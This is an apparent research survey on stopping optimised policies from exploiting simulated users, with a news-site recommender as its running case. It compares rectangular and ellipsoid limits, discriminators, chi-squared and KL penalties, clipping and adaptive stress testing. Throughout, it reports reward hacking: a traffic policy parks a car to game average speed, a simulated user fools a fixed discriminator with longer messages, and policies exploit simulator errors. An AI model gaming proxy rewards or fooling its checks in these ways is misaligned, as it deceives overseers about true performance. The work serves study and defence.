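The rectangular alternative takes little computation but includes many implausible users. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this by comparing the rectangular set to a cube and the non-rectangular set to a ball inside it. The cube's corners represent large errors in every dimension at once, which they consider very unlikely. The ball's share of the cube's volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, and is only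 0.25% in ten dimensions. This share measures volume rather than probability, and positive correlations between errors would make some corners much less rare.

With coupled sets, a policy can also do better by using past observations, because what happens in one state is evidence about the others. This gains nothing when the sets are rectangular and convex (without dents or gaps). Grand-Clément constructs an example with two states in which the same unknown probability governs every move. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a total reward of −3.33, while a policy that uses its first observed move to estimate the probability guarantees −2.66.

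Not every joint limit is expensive, though. An ellipsoid on the reader's ten quantities at one moment concerns a single state, so the state-by-state method still works. The cost comes from limits that span many moments or tie together responses in different situations, and some of those have shortcuts too:

- **Counting.** In a model called "lightning does not strike twice", the adversary may depart from the expected probabilities at most k times. Grand-Clément solves it by adding the number of departures so far to the state, which needs k + 1 copies of every state. If a news reader could reach the corner on at most three days a month, a simulator would need four copies. Giving each of the ten quantities its own allowance of three days would take 4¹⁰ copies, or about a million.
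- **Shared factors.** Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, let a few underlying factors determine all the probabilities, with an independent limit on each factor. They give an efficient algorithm and report policies that are less cautious than those from rectangular sets. Their rewards depend only on the current state and action, and Grand-Clément proves that the problem is NP-hard, even with a single factor, if the reward may also depend on the next state. A reward for shifting someone's belief does depend on the next state.
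- **A single ball.** Kumar and colleagues point out that the usual proof of hardness needs sets with many flat sides, so it does not apply to one limit on overall distance. They treat the ball as a union of infinitely many rectangular sets and derive methods for finding the worst case. This makes such limits potentially tractable, but it doesn't make them as simple as separate caps.

### Thresholds that depend on each other

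The closest machine-learning experiment limits several rewards instead of several kinds of user behaviour. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward came from two automatic scores. One compared the reply's wording with that of a reference reply, and the other checked whether both had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score, averaged from other measures of text quality and variety, stood in for human judgement.

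Training the model on either of the two reward scores alone raised the evaluation score at first and then lowered it. The turning point is a natural threshold, beyond which more reward makes the replies worse. When a surface was fitted to show how the evaluation score depended on both rewards together, its highest point was not at the two separately measured thresholds. Training towards this joint point worked better than training towards the separate thresholds, and moving the joint thresholds 10% up or down made the results worse.

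During training, the algorithm raises the weight on a score below its threshold and lowers the weight on one above it. These weights estimate shadow prices, so the designer does not have to choose them in advance. The method was more stable than ordinary training when the researchers ran both for three times as long.

This is good evidence that a designer should set thresholds together, but it doesn't show that caps work. The most successful version held both scores at their thresholds while keeping the model as close as possible to its original behaviour. The version most like the news reader's caps maximised the rewards, using the thresholds only as upper limits. It stayed within those limits but performed worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. For the news site, the equivalent of the most successful version would set a realistic target for the whole combination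 of quantities and reward staying near normal behaviour.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between joint and separate thresholds to correlation between the scores, but they did not test this by varying the correlation. They used one small model, two scores and no human judges, and they say the method needs testing with more components. Finding the thresholds also requires measuring the true objective occasionally. A later study, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), used the method as a baseline but with only one reward model, so it did not test joint thresholds further.

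### The best reader is still on the edge

If the reward always rises in some direction, the reader with the highest reward is on the boundary of the permitted region, whatever its shape. A joint limit can make readers on that boundary more plausible, but it can't stop the policy from pushing readers there. A designer who counts the values near their caps can also miss the problem under a joint limit. In the independent case, the ellipsoid's highest-reward reader has every value at 1.35, so none is within 0.1 of its cap and the count is zero. The designer should check Mahalanobis distances instead, because half of real readers are less than 3.1 from the average, while a fully optimised population would cluster at 4.28.

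Hard clipping makes it especially easy to reach that boundary. Suppose the simulator shrinks all ten values in proportion when a reader falls outside the ellipsoid. A policy that pushes an independent reader to the old corner, at a distance of 5.2, then gets the reader with ten values of 1.35, which is the best point in the ellipsoid, without learning anything about the ellipsoid.

The boundary is only as accurate as the correlations used to shape it, and small errors in them matter. If a designer estimates a correlation of 0.1 when the true value is zero, the ellipsoid allows every quantity to reach 1.87 at once, so they can all reach their caps together. If the estimate is zero and the true value is −0.1, the permitted total is three times what it should be.

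A large site can estimate ordinary correlations precisely, but mostly from readers near the average, whereas the policy pushes simulated users to the extremes. Among 5,000 logged readers, about 250 exceed any given cap. If the quantities are independent, only about 12 exceed two particular caps, and probably none or one exceeds three. The designer therefore has to assume that the pattern among typical readers also holds among extreme ones. That assumption would fail if there were a small group of enthusiasts, like the 1% in the earlier example.

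Real behaviour is also lopsided, whereas the ellipsoid treats equal distances above and below the average as equally plausible. Most readers never comment, so nobody can be far below average on comments, but a few people comment constantly. The designer can at least set the radius without assuming a bell curve, by calculating every logged reader's squared distance and using the 95th percentile of those. A learned model of the joint distribution could capture the lopsided shape, but it would have the same few extreme readers to learn from.

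Behaviours may also correlate differently across the people in the logs than within one person whom a policy is pushing, as the chatbot persona experiment suggested. An ellipsoid fitted to changes within people, measured in a trial that randomly assigned them to different feeds, would better limit what a policy can do to a simulated reader.

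## Learned models of what real users do

A designer can train a program to recognise plausible combinations from examples instead of writing a formula for them. One such program is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell simulated users from real ones, and its score can serve as the joint limit. Unlike an ellipsoid, a discriminator can fit lopsided behaviour such as commenting.

### How a discriminator becomes a limit

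The designer of the news site would take equal numbers of real readers from the logs and simulated readers produced with the current policy, and label each one. A neural network reads each record and outputs a score, d. Training raises d for simulated readers and lowers it for real ones. With enough data and a good enough network, the score approaches

d = log(how common such a reader is in the simulation ÷ how common in the logs)

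A reader who is equally common in the simulation and among real users scores 0, and one who is 20 times as common in the simulation scores 3. The designer can give the policy no reward for readers who score above some threshold, or can reduce the reward more as the score rises.

A discriminator can catch a problem that the ellipsoid misses, because it measures how far the policy has changed the mix of readers, not how unusual one reader is. At a correlation of 0.5, a reader at all ten caps is well inside the ellipsoid, and about 1 real reader in 3,000 is over every cap. If the policy pushes 90% of simulated readers to all ten caps, such readers are 2,700 times as common in the simulation as in the logs, and d is 7.9. If it pushes only 1 in 3,000 there, d is 0 and the policy incurs no penalty.

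The designer has to clip the logged readers at the same caps first. Otherwise the network can pick out simulated readers by their values of exactly 1.645 rather than by how implausible the combination is. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, had a similar problem with chatbot conversations. When their discriminator could also read the chatbot's replies, it identified every simulated conversation, because different chatbots write in different styles. They therefore gave it only the user's messages.

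A discriminator given the site's headlines would likewise penalise any feed for being new, but without them it couldn't check whether a reader's reaction fits what the reader saw.

### Why single steps are not enough

Suppose a real reader's belief rises by 0.02 in half of sessions and falls by 0.02 in the rest, while a policy makes the simulated reader's belief rise every time. A single rise is only twice as common in the simulation as in the logs, so a discriminator can't reliably distinguish the two from one session. Ten rises in a row are 1,024 times as common in the simulation. If the policy instead produces a rise in 60% of sessions, the discriminator needs roughly 270 sessions to distinguish the two patterns with a 5% chance of error either way.

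The designer can give the network the whole sequence, or add a summary of the past, such as the total shift so far, to each day's record. Summaries take less computation but miss some patterns. A population in which every reader spends one day in ten at the corner produces the same daily records as one in which a tenth of readers are there every day.

Averages over many simulated users can also look realistic when the individual users are not. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, then replayed the same sessions with and without each fault to see whether existing quality measures dropped. Three published sets of measures each missed four or five of the ten. None of the three sets detected a simulated user who excused one agent's errors, and their combined scores rose when users were told to approve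 broken work. Both of these faults would raise the reward of a policy trained on such users.

The researchers' measures, which also compare each simulated user with the person it represents, detected all ten faults. The researchers chose both the faults and the measures, so the test favoured those measures. The method is still worth copying. Before training a policy against a discriminator, the designer of the news site could add some simulated readers at all ten caps and check that the discriminator's scores for them rise.

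### A penalty with a guarantee

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the most complete theory of this kind of limit. They start from a base policy, which is an existing, acceptable way of behaving, such as the news site's old feed. A proxy reward is one the designer can measure and uses in place of the true reward. They call the proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

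In one of their examples, the policy controls a few of the cars on a simulated motorway. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised policy parked a car on the slip road, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone behind the parked car waited forever. The correlation no longer held because human drivers hardly ever do this.

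To measure how far a policy has moved from the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues use its occupancy measure:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum over time of γᵗ, counting only the steps t with state s and action a

A policy's occupancy is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less because the discount factor γ is below 1. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the new policy with the base policy. It is the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is zero when the policies behave identically and very large when the new policy often visits state-action pairs that the base policy almost never visits.

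Their main theorem puts a floor under the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it. The leftover part averages zero under the base policy, so a new policy can gain from it only by visiting some states more often than the base policy does. The square root is the most it can gain that way, so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

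Suppose the reader's total has a correlation of 0.8 with how much readers really value the site, and a policy raises all ten quantities by the same amount in everyone. If the quantities follow bell curves and have no caps, χ² is e^(D²) − 1, where D is the rise in the average total in standard deviations. When D is 0.5, the true gain is at least 0.23. This guaranteed minimum peaks at 0.29, when D is about 0.8, and disappears once D passes about 1.3. Moving the average reader to the corner would require a D of 2.2, even if the quantities had a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

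In training, the policy maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ sets the penalty's strength. Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a complicated simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator. In each round they run both policies, retrain the discriminator to tell their visits apart, subtract a penalty proportional to e^d from the reward, and update the policy.

The usual penalty in language-model training, the KL divergence, grows linearly with d. If a kind of reader becomes ten times as over-represented, the KL penalty on that reader rises by only 2.3, while e^d rises tenfold. This difference matters most when the reward occasionally has enormous errors.

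### Penalising states or actions

A simpler approach penalises a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy, without looking at where those actions lead. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches on the motorway and in three other settings. In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political damage. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the policy gives insulin and the proxy rewards spending less on it. In the last setting, a language model writes replies, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the "true" reward.

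The table shows the true reward with the chi-squared version of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as actions |
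| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

The action penalty stopped the worst behaviour in every task, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did no better than the base policy. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions barely change, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Similarly, about a third of a full push each day is enough to hold the news reader's trust at its cap.

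Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty of this form on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. Their example has a good state and a bad state, and the policy can never leave the bad one. If the base policy has a 1% chance of moving from good to bad at each step and a new policy has a 2% chance, their actions are almost identical. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the good state falls from a half to a third.

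However, penalising states alone isn't reliably better. In traffic, it was the worst of the three penalties and hardly improved on the base policy. Penalising states and actions together beat penalising actions alone in all three tasks where the two differ, so it is the safer default.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for the language model because each episode is one prompt and one reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ in longer conversations, where simulated users are needed.

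These figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because they come from whichever penalty strength gave the most true reward, and a designer can't measure true reward during training. Other strengths can give much worse results. With a quarter of the best strength, the traffic policy with the state-and-action penalty scored −54.35, nearly as bad as with no penalty. With five times the best strength, the glucose policy scored −113.3, worse than the base policy.

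Laidlaw and colleagues also assume that the simulator is right and the reward is wrong. On the news site, a simulated reader may respond wrongly as well, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. The penalty should still help, because it keeps the policy close to the behaviour the simulator was fitted to, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

### The judge as a new target

A policy can also exploit a fixed discriminator by searching for simulated readers who score as real and still give a high reward, just as it searches for the best point on the edge of an ellipsoid. Retraining the discriminator makes this harder, because once simulated readers cluster in one region, the next version learns that readers there are usually simulated.

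Gul and colleagues tested this, but they trained the simulated user itself rather than a policy that interacts with it. They started with a language model that imitated people's messages to chatbots, then used reinforcement learning to make it state a given request completely while sounding like a person. They varied only the reward for naturalness. A conversation passed their final test if at least one of three detectors rated it more likely human than not.

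| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |
| Language model giving a rating | 14.0% |
| Language model comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulated user less natural than using no naturalness reward. In early runs with a fixed discriminator, the simulated user maximised its naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. When the discriminator was retrained, half of each new training set came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so the examples still included earlier ways of gaming the reward.

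The 71.8% pass rate overstates how well the retrained discriminator worked, because the model already passed 68.2% of the time before reinforcement learning began. On the strictest detector, which Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulator, the model's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 out of 100. Real conversations scored 96.4, and the model trained with no naturalness reward scored 6.6. Retraining prevented a collapse, but a fresh discriminator could still tell the model's conversations from real ones quite easily.

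A fixed judge doesn't always fail. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model compare each simulated reply with the real person's reply on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means the simulated reply seems far more likely to be the human's. They capped the reward at a score of 5 because early runs had produced replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. They also penalised replies much longer or shorter than the real reply, which rules out the trick that beat the fixed discriminator.

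When 360 people tried to pick out the real reply, they chose the simulated one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit, up from 49% and 41% before this training. The chat figure is significantly above 50%, so even with the cap, simulated chat replies seemed slightly more human than real ones. The judge also scored single replies rather than whole conversations, and nobody has tested which of these differences from Gul and colleagues' setup mattered.

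A policy facing a simulated reader has less direct control over the judge than these simulators had, because it can only choose what the reader sees, not write the reader's comments. It still has the same incentive, and nothing in these results suggests that a fixed judge would be safe against it.

### Correcting the simulator where the policy exploits it

A discriminator makes the policy avoid the simulator's errors. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose fixing the errors instead, starting with those a policy could exploit. In their game, one player looks for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference.

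Dann and colleagues' algorithm repeats three steps. First, a critic network compares real and simulated outcomes of the same action in the same state to find where the simulator's predictions are worst. Next, a second policy, whose reward is the size of those errors, acts in the real environment to gather data where the simulator is weak. The simulator then learns from the new data. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap in value is at most a constant times the total error that such a policy can collect.

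In five control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with ordinary training on data that under-represented those regions. In the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. That is worthwhile if policies exploit the sensitive region. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained only in the corrected simulator performed close to optimally in the real environment, while those trained in a conventionally trained simulator failed on three of the four.

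The "real" environment was a physics program, and the algorithm took a million steps in it. A news site can't do that with people. To test its simulator, it would have to show readers the feeds whose effects the simulator predicts least accurately, which could push them towards every plausibility limit at once.

Old logs are not an adequate substitute, because the bound Dann and colleagues give for them grows in proportion to how much more often a policy reaches a situation than that situation appears in the logs. For a policy that takes 90% of readers to the corner, that factor is at least 2,700. Trying the policy at partial strength and refitting the simulator after each trial seems a reasonable compromise, because each trial supplies real responses from situations a little closer to the corner.

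Another option is to build a better simulator before training the agent. *MIMESIS* replaces a prompted language model with one trained on human conversations and on people's own notes about why they wrote each message. This model also learns 13 awkward habits found in real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. The researchers then freeze the simulator and train agents against it.

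These agents averaged 29.54 points across nine unfamiliar user models, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. Their lead ranged from 1.46 to 4.55 points. It was 4.25 points even with GPT-5.6, where the agents trained with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, might have had an advantage.

This is good evidence that an agent trained with a learned simulator learns less about one model's habits. But none of the nine was a person. Suh and colleagues' assistant also improved under an unfamiliar simulator, and people didn't notice the improvement. A frozen simulator keeps its errors, so a policy that trained for long enough could still find them.

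### What past behaviour leaves out

All these models learn from what people did under some earlier policy, so they can treat an improvement as an error. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe support logs in which an unhelpful agent annoyed its customers and an annotator labelled the customers "easily frustrated". A simulator trained on such labels can keep producing angry replies even when a new agent gives perfect answers. Their remedies include describing users only by traits fixed before the conversation, and updating the user's mood at each turn based on the conversation so far.

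A discriminator has a related fault, in that it can penalise a policy for pleasing people. If the old feed annoyed 30% of readers and a better one annoys 5%, contented readers make up 95% of the simulation but only 70% of the logs. The discriminator therefore gives them a positive score, which reduces the policy's reward. Comparing reactions to the same story, as Dann and colleagues' critic does with states and actions, avoids this wherever the logs contain enough similar cases.

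If the logs contain no such cases, no comparison is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies only to policies that stick to things the base policy already did, so it can't certify an improvement that depends on something new. A discriminator can likewise miss a new harm. If no logged reader has ever been at the corner, every example the discriminator sees there is simulated, so it learns to classify such readers as fake with great confidence, even if the corner is a real weakness.

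Ignoring a real weakness because the discriminator rejects the simulated readers who show it does little harm in training, since the policy only fails to learn how to exploit that weakness. It defeats the purpose of a safety test, so there the designer should keep the rejected readers, work out which feeds produced them, and try weak versions of those feeds on real people. If the real readers start to move the same way, the designer should add their records to the real examples before training the discriminator again.

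## Soft penalties compared with hard clipping

The designer has to decide what happens when the policy pushes a reader past a limit, whether that limit is set by a cap, an ellipsoid or a discriminator's score. Hard clipping discards the excess, while a soft penalty deducts reward for it. A penalty keeps readers away from the corner only if it starts in the right place and is strong enough for all ten quantities together.

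### Four ways to enforce a cap

Suppose a policy pushes the news reader's session length to 3 standard deviations above average, well past the cap of 1.645. The simulator or the training program can respond in four ways, which are easy to confuse:

- Hard clipping records the value as 1.645, and the run continues.
- Termination ends the run, so the policy earns nothing more from that reader.
- An adjustable multiplier deducts reward for the excess, at a rate that keeps rising until the excess is gone.
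- A soft penalty deducts reward according to a formula that the designer fixes in advance.

Under hard clipping, the reward is flat above the cap, so unless strong pushes reduce the reward in some other way, the policy gains nothing by pushing less. Overshooting can even increase the average reward. Suppose session length varies unpredictably by 0.2 standard deviations around the policy's target. If the target is the cap, half the sessions fall short, and the clipped average is 0.08 below the cap. If the target is 0.4 higher, the clipped average is less than 0.002 below the cap. The clipped log doesn't show this overshoot, and the designer has to calculate any penalty before clipping, because a clipped value never exceeds the cap.

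The effect of termination depends on how much reward the policy expects from the rest of the run. If a reader near the corner gives a reward of 16 a day and 20 days remain, the policy loses 320 by ending the run. It will therefore hold all ten quantities just below their caps, which is hardly better than the corner. If the reader gives −3 a day, the policy avoids a loss of 60 by ending the run, so it has reason to push some quantity to its cap as fast as possible. Singh's robot policy, for example, learned to end its episodes immediately. Some simulators end runs simply because real people leave. Shi and colleagues end a virtual shopper's session after a maximum number of pages.

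Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain how an adjustable multiplier works. For the session cap, the policy maximises R − λ(x − c), where x is session length, c is the cap and λ is the multiplier. As training goes on, the program keeps updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(x − c))

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier λ rises while sessions are longer than the cap and falls while they are shorter. It settles only when x is at the cap and λ equals the cap's shadow price, which is 1 for the news reader.

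With a reward this simple, x rises whenever λ is below 1 and falls whenever λ is above 1, so x and λ can circle the solution indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues report that on a small test problem, plain updates fail to converge and damping them fixes this. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the constraint is impossible to satisfy. If the designer gives each of the ten caps its own multiplier, the policy still ends up at the corner, but without the hidden overshoot.

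### Three penalties on one quantity

Soft penalties differ in where they start and how fast they grow. The table shows where session length ends up under three of them if each unit of x adds 1 to the reward. The penalty's strength is k.

| Penalty | Amount deducted | Best value of x | Best value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, from the average | (k/2)x² | 1/k | 0.5 |
| Quadratic, from the cap | (k/2)(x − c)² above c | c + 1/k | 2.145 |
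| Linear, from the cap | k(x − c) above c | c, if k is above 1 | 1.645 |

The policy stops increasing x when the penalty for one more unit equals the reward. If the quadratic penalty is measured from the average, it rises by kx per extra unit, which equals the reward of 1 when x is 1/k. If the penalty starts at the cap, its slope there is zero, so a small step over the cap adds almost no penalty and the policy always exceeds the cap. A larger k shrinks the violation but never removes it. At k = 10, sessions still run half a minute over.

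A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere past the cap. If k is above 1, any step over the cap adds more penalty than reward, so the policy stops at the cap. If k is below 1, every step adds more reward than penalty, so the penalty doesn't stop the policy.

*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimisation, calls a penalty exact if a single optimisation with it can solve the original constrained problem. The quadratic penalty is generally not exact at any strength. The linear penalty is exact, at least near the solution, once its strength exceeds the largest multiplier, or shadow price. For example, if session length has a weight of 5 in the reward, the linear penalty has to be stronger than 5.

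The chapter also gives an example in which a quadratic penalty fails completely. The objective improves by 5 times the square of a variable, and any penalty with a coefficient below 10 grows too slowly to offset this. A weak quadratic penalty would fail in the same way if a simulator error made reward grow with the square of session length.

### Ten penalties together

At the corner, no quantity is above its cap, so penalties that start at the caps deduct nothing. With ten linear penalties of strength 2, the policy stops at the corner. With ten quadratic ones, it raises every quantity to 2.145, for a total of 21.45 instead of 16.45. Replacing hard clipping with these quadratic penalties therefore makes the simulated reader less plausible.

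Unlike hard clipping, quadratic penalties on deviations from the average add up across quantities, to (k/2)(x₁² + … + x₁₀²). If the quantities are independent, this is k/2 times the squared Mahalanobis distance, so readers with the same penalty form a sphere around the average reader. At k = 1, the reader at the corner, where every quantity is at its limit, incurs a penalty of 13.5, which reduces the total from 16.45 to 2.9. The highest total after the penalty is 5, reached when every quantity is 1 and the penalty halves the original total of 10.

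However, this reader is still above average in everything, and the penalty has to be strong enough. The best value of each quantity is 1/k, however many other quantities there are. A designer who tunes k on session length alone, so that the best session length equals the old cap, will choose k = 0.61. If the designer then uses that k for all ten quantities, the best point is again the corner, where every quantity is at its old cap. To keep the best reader inside the ellipsoid that holds 95% of real readers, k has to be at least 0.74.

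Correlations matter as much for a penalty as for an ellipsoid. If every pair of quantities has a correlation of −0.1 and the designer ignores this, a penalty with k = 1 still produces a reader with every quantity at 1. That reader is 10 standard deviations from the average. Using the true Mahalanobis distance in the penalty reduces each quantity to 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, the same correction raises each quantity to 5.5, so the designer would need to use a much larger k or keep the caps. For any ellipsoid, some value of k leads to the same reader, so the penalty has the same weaknesses as the ellipsoid.

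A penalty that starts at the average also deducts reward for ordinary enthusiasm, such as when a reader starts to open a few more articles because the feed has improved. The designer can avoid this with a linear penalty on Mahalanobis distance that starts only at 4.28, the edge of the ellipsoid. The policy then stops at the edge, just as it would under a hard joint limit, if the penalty per unit of distance is greater than the resulting rise in the best total. That rise is 3.16 per unit if the quantities are independent and 7.42 if their correlation is 0.5.

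### Smaller rewards for large actions

The penalty on large actions that Shi and colleagues used to train their search policy is an early case of a soft penalty improving results with real people. Ideally, they would have penalised the new policy for differing from the old one, but the old policy was not available to compare it with. Instead, they replaced the reward r with

r′ = r / (1 + ρ max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

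where ‖a‖ is the norm, or length, of the action vector, μ is the threshold and ρ is the strength. In their tests, ρ was 1 and μ was 0.01. An action with a norm of 0.51 therefore keeps two-thirds of its reward, and one with a norm of 1.01 keeps half. The reward is 1 when a shopper buys something and 0 otherwise, so the second action would have to double the chance of a purchase to be worth as much as one below the threshold.

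The formula divides the reward, so it can never turn a positive reward negative, which would give the policy a reason to end sessions early. The norm combines all the components of the action, so an action with many moderately large components loses reward even if no single component is unusually large.

In live tests, the formula raised both the number and the value of goods sold compared with a policy trained without any limit. This result does not show that the penalty worked better than clipping the actions would have. The formula limits the search engine's actions, not the shopper's responses.

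### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers who test driving systems have penalised implausible behaviour by simulated people directly. Their method, adaptive stress testing, trains a policy to cause a failure such as a collision. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give its reward, which has three cases:

- 0 if the failure happens;
- −α − βf if the run ends without a failure, where α is a large number and f is an optional hint, such as the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian;
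- a deduction at every other step, which is larger for less likely events.

If the deduction for each event is the negative logarithm of its probability, the deductions add up to the negative logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. With a large enough α, even a very unlikely collision gets a higher reward than no collision, but the most likely collision gets the highest reward.

The designer of the news site could use the same idea to look for harm, by searching for the most plausible reader whose total is at least 12 instead of for the highest reward. If the quantities are independent, that reader has every quantity at 1.2, and only about 1 real reader in 13,500 has a higher total. At a correlation of 0.5, about 1 in 19 does, so the site should take the result seriously.

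Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The policy controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor measurements of them. At each step, the deduction was log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance of these choices from their expected values under the model. The later version in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) deducts M itself.

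The choice between these formulas determines what kind of implausible behaviour the search prefers. Suppose the policy needs to shift a pedestrian by 4 units in total, over four steps:

| Deduction per step | 1 unit in each of four steps | 4 units in one step |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + M) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| M | 4 | 4 |
| M²/2, which matches a bell curve | 2 | 8 |

A logarithmic penalty favours one large deviation, while a quadratic penalty favours small, sustained ones. In one crosswalk scenario, a search algorithm left tiny sensor errors in every step, which together raised its total deduction from 71 to 131. A logarithmic penalty on the news reader would favour someone who behaves normally for weeks and then does something extreme for a day.

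The most likely failure isn't always informative. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to produce unavoidable failures and to find the same kinds repeatedly.

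The search may also miss the most likely failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to its view of a nearby vehicle. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs, while adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model to sample varied failures, caused collisions in about 3% of runs, but those collisions were much more likely, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Putting plausibility in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will find the most plausible way to succeed.

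### When a divergence penalty fails

The quadratic penalty applies to each simulated reader separately. Language-model training more often penalises the change in the whole distribution of outputs, usually with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more common each output has become. For normally distributed quantities, a KL penalty of strength k moves the average reader to the same point as the quadratic penalty does, but readers keep their natural variation around that point.

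With other distributions, the KL penalty can fail badly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. They prove that if it is, some policies get arbitrarily high measured reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, but produce no more true value than the original policy.

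The policy in the proof almost always behaves normally but very rarely produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose its error exceeds some threshold t in a fraction 10/t of outputs, which raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The table shows how far this policy differs from the original when the original's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed). The last column measures the difference with the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead.

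| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 | 16.1 |

With a heavy tail, the KL cost of the same gain shrinks towards nothing, whereas with a light tail it stays near 10.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which score a language model's replies, and mostly found light ones. In one model, they searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

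More encouragingly, they also prove that the true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has a light tail with no upper limit. But they think real reward errors often depend on the true value. Errors in a simulated reader probably do too, since they are likely to be largest near the corner, where the measured reward is highest.

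This gives hard caps an advantage. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, and with ten caps no reader can give more than 16.45. With only a KL penalty, a few simulated readers with absurdly long sessions could dominate training. A sensible combination clips the values that count towards the reward and calculates the penalty on the unclipped ones. But clipping could hide extreme harm in a safety test, much as the trading program in Kwa and colleagues' example ignores huge losses because its reward is clipped.

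Zhang, Li and colleagues replied in 2026 with *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, which proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. This grows much faster than KL when an output becomes far more common. At order 2, it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for many heavy-tailed errors, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in measured reward. Their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³, but the argument behind Laidlaw and colleagues' bound does, because such errors still have finite variance.

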